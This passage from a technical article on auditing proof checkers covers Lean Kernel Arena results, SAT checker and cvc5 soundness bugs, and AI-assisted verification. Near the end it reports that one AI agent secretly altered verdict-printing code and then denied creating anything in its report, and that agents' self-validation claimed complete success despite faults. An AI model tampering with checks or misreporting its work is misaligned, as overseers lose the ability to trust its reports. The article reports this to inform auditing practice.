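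Of the checkers, 27 accepted no invalid proof, and the other nine accepted between one and six. Some of the 27 avoided errors partly by declining to judge some proofs. A checker written in TeX, a language for typesetting documents, declined 17 of the invalid proofs and 50 of the valid ones, yet it ranks above lean4lean because declining doesn't count as an error. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* explains that the site records every failure of nanoda as a rejection, so a crash on an invalid proof would count as a correct answer.

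A checker's description cannot replace testing it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the program as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the program accepted two invalid proofs.

The tests are public, and developers use them to find and fix mistakes, so a perfect score mainly shows that a checker no longer makes the mistakes already in the collection. For this reason, the rule of thumb isn't reliable here, though it would put the official kernel's miss rate below about 3% for 97 rejections out of 97. In February 2026 Breitner reported that the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean could each pass every test, although not all with the same version of Lean. All three turned out to have soundness bugs that summer. The collection now includes a test called nested-unused-param, which, judging by its name, covers the bug behind the Collatz "disproof".

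### Comparing independent implementations

Another way to find unanticipated mistakes is to run two verifiers on the same certificates and investigate every disagreement. This misses any mistake that both verifiers make.

Suppose each of two verifiers misses 1% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of errors get past both. If the second instead misses a fifth of the errors the first misses, 0.2% get past both, 20 times as many. Each verifier's miss rate is 1% in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. The auditor has to compare which errors each one misses.

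In the Arena's results, the nine checkers with false passes accepted invalid proofs 29 times, an average of 0.3 times per test, but six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof. Two pairs among the six have matching names and probably share code, but counting each pair as one project still leaves four that made the same mistake. Judging by the tests' names, 16 of the 29 false passes involved nested types, the feature behind the Collatz case. Some parts of a verifier are hard to get right, and separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same parts.

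A checker copied from another is more likely to share its bugs. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean comes directly from the official kernel, probably shares some of its bugs, and is "not really an independent implementation". In the Collatz case, lean4lean and the official kernel did share a bug.

Philipp's agents wrote two checkers for most kinds of certificate, in different programming languages and with proofs in different systems. For one kind, the pair agreed on all 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 that both had to reject. Comparing them also exposed six differences in how they read input files. But the agents writing the second checker could read the specifications and proofs for the first, and nearly all the agents used the same AI model. Philipp acknowledges that both checkers may therefore make the same errors, and suggests using a different family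 of models for one checker in each pair.

### Proving the checker correct

A proof about the checker can rule out mistakes that nobody planted, including ones that every other checker shares. Carneiro considers testing most useful against frequent, minor errors. Soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

Proofs that a checker is correct vary in how much they cover. CakeML is a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, so a proof about a CakeML program can extend to the machine code that runs. The checker cake_lpr, which checks proofs from a widely used type of solver, has this guarantee. Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, also uses CakeML, and its compiled program has been proved to accept only theorems that are valid in its logic. Users still have to trust the proof assistant that checked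 these proofs, the mathematical description of the processor, and the hardware.

One of Philipp's checkers does the same job as cake_lpr and ran about eight times faster in an informal comparison, but its users must also trust the ordinary Rust compiler.

The proof that lean4lean is correct is unfinished. While formalising Lean's logic, Carneiro found an error in his earlier work, in a lemma behind several basic properties, including that an expression can't have two genuinely different types. His paper therefore lists these properties as conjectures. Lean's logic can be sound without them, but the lean4lean proof would need them in some form. Con-leche and con-ron, whose formal proofs are about accepting only true theorems, declined the tests they didn't support and accepted no invalid proof in the Arena.

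A formally verified checker can still print the wrong answer. In Philipp's experiment, an altered version of one checker passed verification and then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the theorem covered the decision to accept or reject a proof but not the code that reported it. The agents extended the proof to the point where the program chooses which result to print. The few lines that print it still have no proof, so another program blocks any change to them.

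The theorem also covers only soundness, so a checker that rejected certain valid proofs would still satisfy it. An auditor would notice this gap only by reading the specification.

### Faulty SAT checkers and a proof of the wrong problem

Philipp's tests also found defects in established tools for *SAT*, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Engineers turn many security questions into this form, such as whether an attack on a system is possible. If a solver finds a combination that works, anyone can check it. But an answer of "unsatisfiable", which here means that no attack exists, gives people nothing to check, like a neural-network verifier's "holds", so solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check.

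The following conditions, for example, can't all hold:

> x or y
>
> x or not y
>
> not x or y
>
> not x or not y

If x is false, the first condition makes y true and the second makes it false. So x must be true, but then the third makes y true and the fourth makes it false. A certificate records these steps and the conditions each one uses, so the checker only has to follow the references.

Three checking programs accepted proofs that satisfiable conditions were unsatisfiable:

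| Program | Error |
| --- | --- |
| lrat-check, distributed with drat-trim | Accepts a final step whose references don't lead to a contradiction |
| lrat-trim, version 0.2.0 | Accepts a step that relies on a condition that is always true, as if it forced a value |
| drat-trim | Reads a number that begins with 0 in base 8, so "010" becomes 8 |

Lrat-check accepted a proof that "x or y" and "not x or y" contradict each other, although both hold whenever y is true. Comparing it with other checkers revealed 229 cases of this error. Drat-trim's logic was correct, but it misread its input. Given the conditions "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false", with the 10 written as 010, it read the second as "variable 8 is false" and found a contradiction that wasn't there.

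The same thing can happen before the proof reaches the checker. Sundance is a new solver for program verification that produces proofs. One short input has instructions to assume that x is 1, withdraw that assumption, and then assume that x is 2. The input is satisfiable, since x can be 2. But Sundance ignores the instruction to withdraw, so it answers "unsatisfiable" and proves that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified SAT checker correctly accepted the proof, which is valid for the problem that Sundance passed on.

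An auditor who looked only at the proof and the checker would have missed this error. To catch it, the checker has to read the user's original input and confirm that the proof uses only assumptions that are still in force. Philipp's checkers for this kind of solver do this, so the code that reads the input becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### An error in a solver used to audit circuits

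Auditors depend on verifiers too. Several tools that search for missing constraints in circuits rely on the solver cvc5, because it can reason directly about finite fields. Each tool uses cvc5 to search for a witness that satisfies the circuit but breaks the desired property. If cvc5 returns "unsatisfiable", the tool reports that the circuit has the property.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a wrong "unsatisfiable" that the company came across while testing NAVe, its verifier for programs in the language Noir. TBTL reduced the problem to one equation:

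> 2a + b = 4

In a large finite field this has many solutions, such as a = 2 and b = 0, but cvc5 reported that it had none. Its "split" solver looks for expressions that resemble binary numbers, and it treated a and b as binary digits even though nothing required them to be 0 or 1. Two binary digits can represent at most 3, so the solver ruled out 4.

Here cvc5 treated values as binary digits without first confirming that they were. Circuit programmers make the same mistake when they forget the constraint that makes a value a binary digit, and cvc5 is a tool meant to catch it. The fix, merged into cvc5 on 27 February 2026, moved six lines so that the check comes first.

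TBTL doesn't name any circuit that passed an audit because of the bug. The open-source version of Picus, the tool Veridise used on RISC Zero, relies on the same solver, so its earlier results may be worth repeating with the corrected solver. Auditors could also compare results with cvc5's older finite-field solver, but cvc5's developers built the split solver because the older method becomes extremely slow on these expressions.

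### What AI adds to an audit, and what it misses

In 2026, AI-assisted audits found flaws that years of expert review had missed, including the missing constraint in Orchard. AI also suits work that people find tedious, such as listing every hypothesis of every theorem, which is how Alex Hicks found the contradiction in the SLTI theorem. Philipp's experiment suggests that AI makes it practical to build verified checkers for tools that had none.

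The same experiment shows that an AI's tests of its own work may be of little use. Philipp's agents had written a program to read one type of input, along with tests for it. A review deliberately introduced 18 errors into the program, and the tests missed 15 of them. Three of those 15 were soundness errors, such as confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". After the agents added 101 tests, the tests caught all 18. In another case, a test that was supposed to compare files had the wrong file names and compared nothing. The agent responsible for combining the work noticed this mistake itself.

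Separate reviews did much better than the agents' own validation, which had reported complete success every time. Four of the six reviews of the specification for translating programs into solver questions found faults. The faults found in the fourth review together produced a false pass. Two trusted programs interpreted the same name differently, so one accepted a translation that the other interpreted as a different question. The reviewers were also AI agents, but they worked separately and looked for a specific counterexample.

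Philipp then planted defects in the whole process to see which ones the automatic checks would stop:

| Planted defect | Number tried | Not stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False SAT proof | 5 | 0 |
| Fault in the translation to solver questions | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden unproved assumption | 4 | 2 |
| Test that tests nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

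The verified parts stopped every defect, but the ordinary software that enforced the rules let most of its defects through. The repaired process stopped every defect in the table, but the agents had written the repairs with those defects in mind, so this result is much weaker evidence about new defects.

The defects were also limited to those someone thought to plant. Philipp had first told AI agents to attack the process freely, but the models' safeguards refused or stopped the attempt. Before that, one agent had altered the code that prints the verdict, then claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. An auditor who uses AI therefore has to check the files as well as the agent's report.

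### Checking what is actually running

An audit covers only particular versions of the code, the verification key and the parameters, so the last step is to check that the system in use matches them. In Philipp's experiment, a separate agent rebuilds each program from scratch and compares the result, bit for bit, with the version its producer supplied. For a cryptographic verifier, the auditor also examines the deployed key, which at FoomCash would have revealed the skipped setup step. The auditor checks version numbers too, since the false Collatz proof got past nanoda only because the repository used an outdated copy.

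A perfect match with the audited version doesn't help if that version was faulty, and rebuilding a program with the same faulty compiler reproduces the error. A tally that doesn't depend on the verifier, like Zcash's turnstile, is therefore useful, although it can only reveal errors that change the total. The operator also needs a way to switch the verifier off, such as RISC Zero's emergency stop, and should keep the certificates where possible so that a corrected verifier can check them again.

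The people responsible should also decide in advance whom they will tell about a flaw, and when. Philipp reported defects in five tools on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers of the solver clasp had fixed both of its defects, and the maintainers of the solver z3 had closed all three of their reports, two with a fix. The development version of lrat-trim already rejected the bad proof, and Sundance's developers planned a repair.

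Drat-trim's maintainers had not replied. Someone had already reported the lrat-check defect publicly and proposed a fix. According to that report, the bug had returned after an earlier repair. Testing every new version against a false certificate saved from that repair would have caught it. Until it is fixed again, users who know about the defect can switch to another checker, but others will keep getting the same "verified" result.
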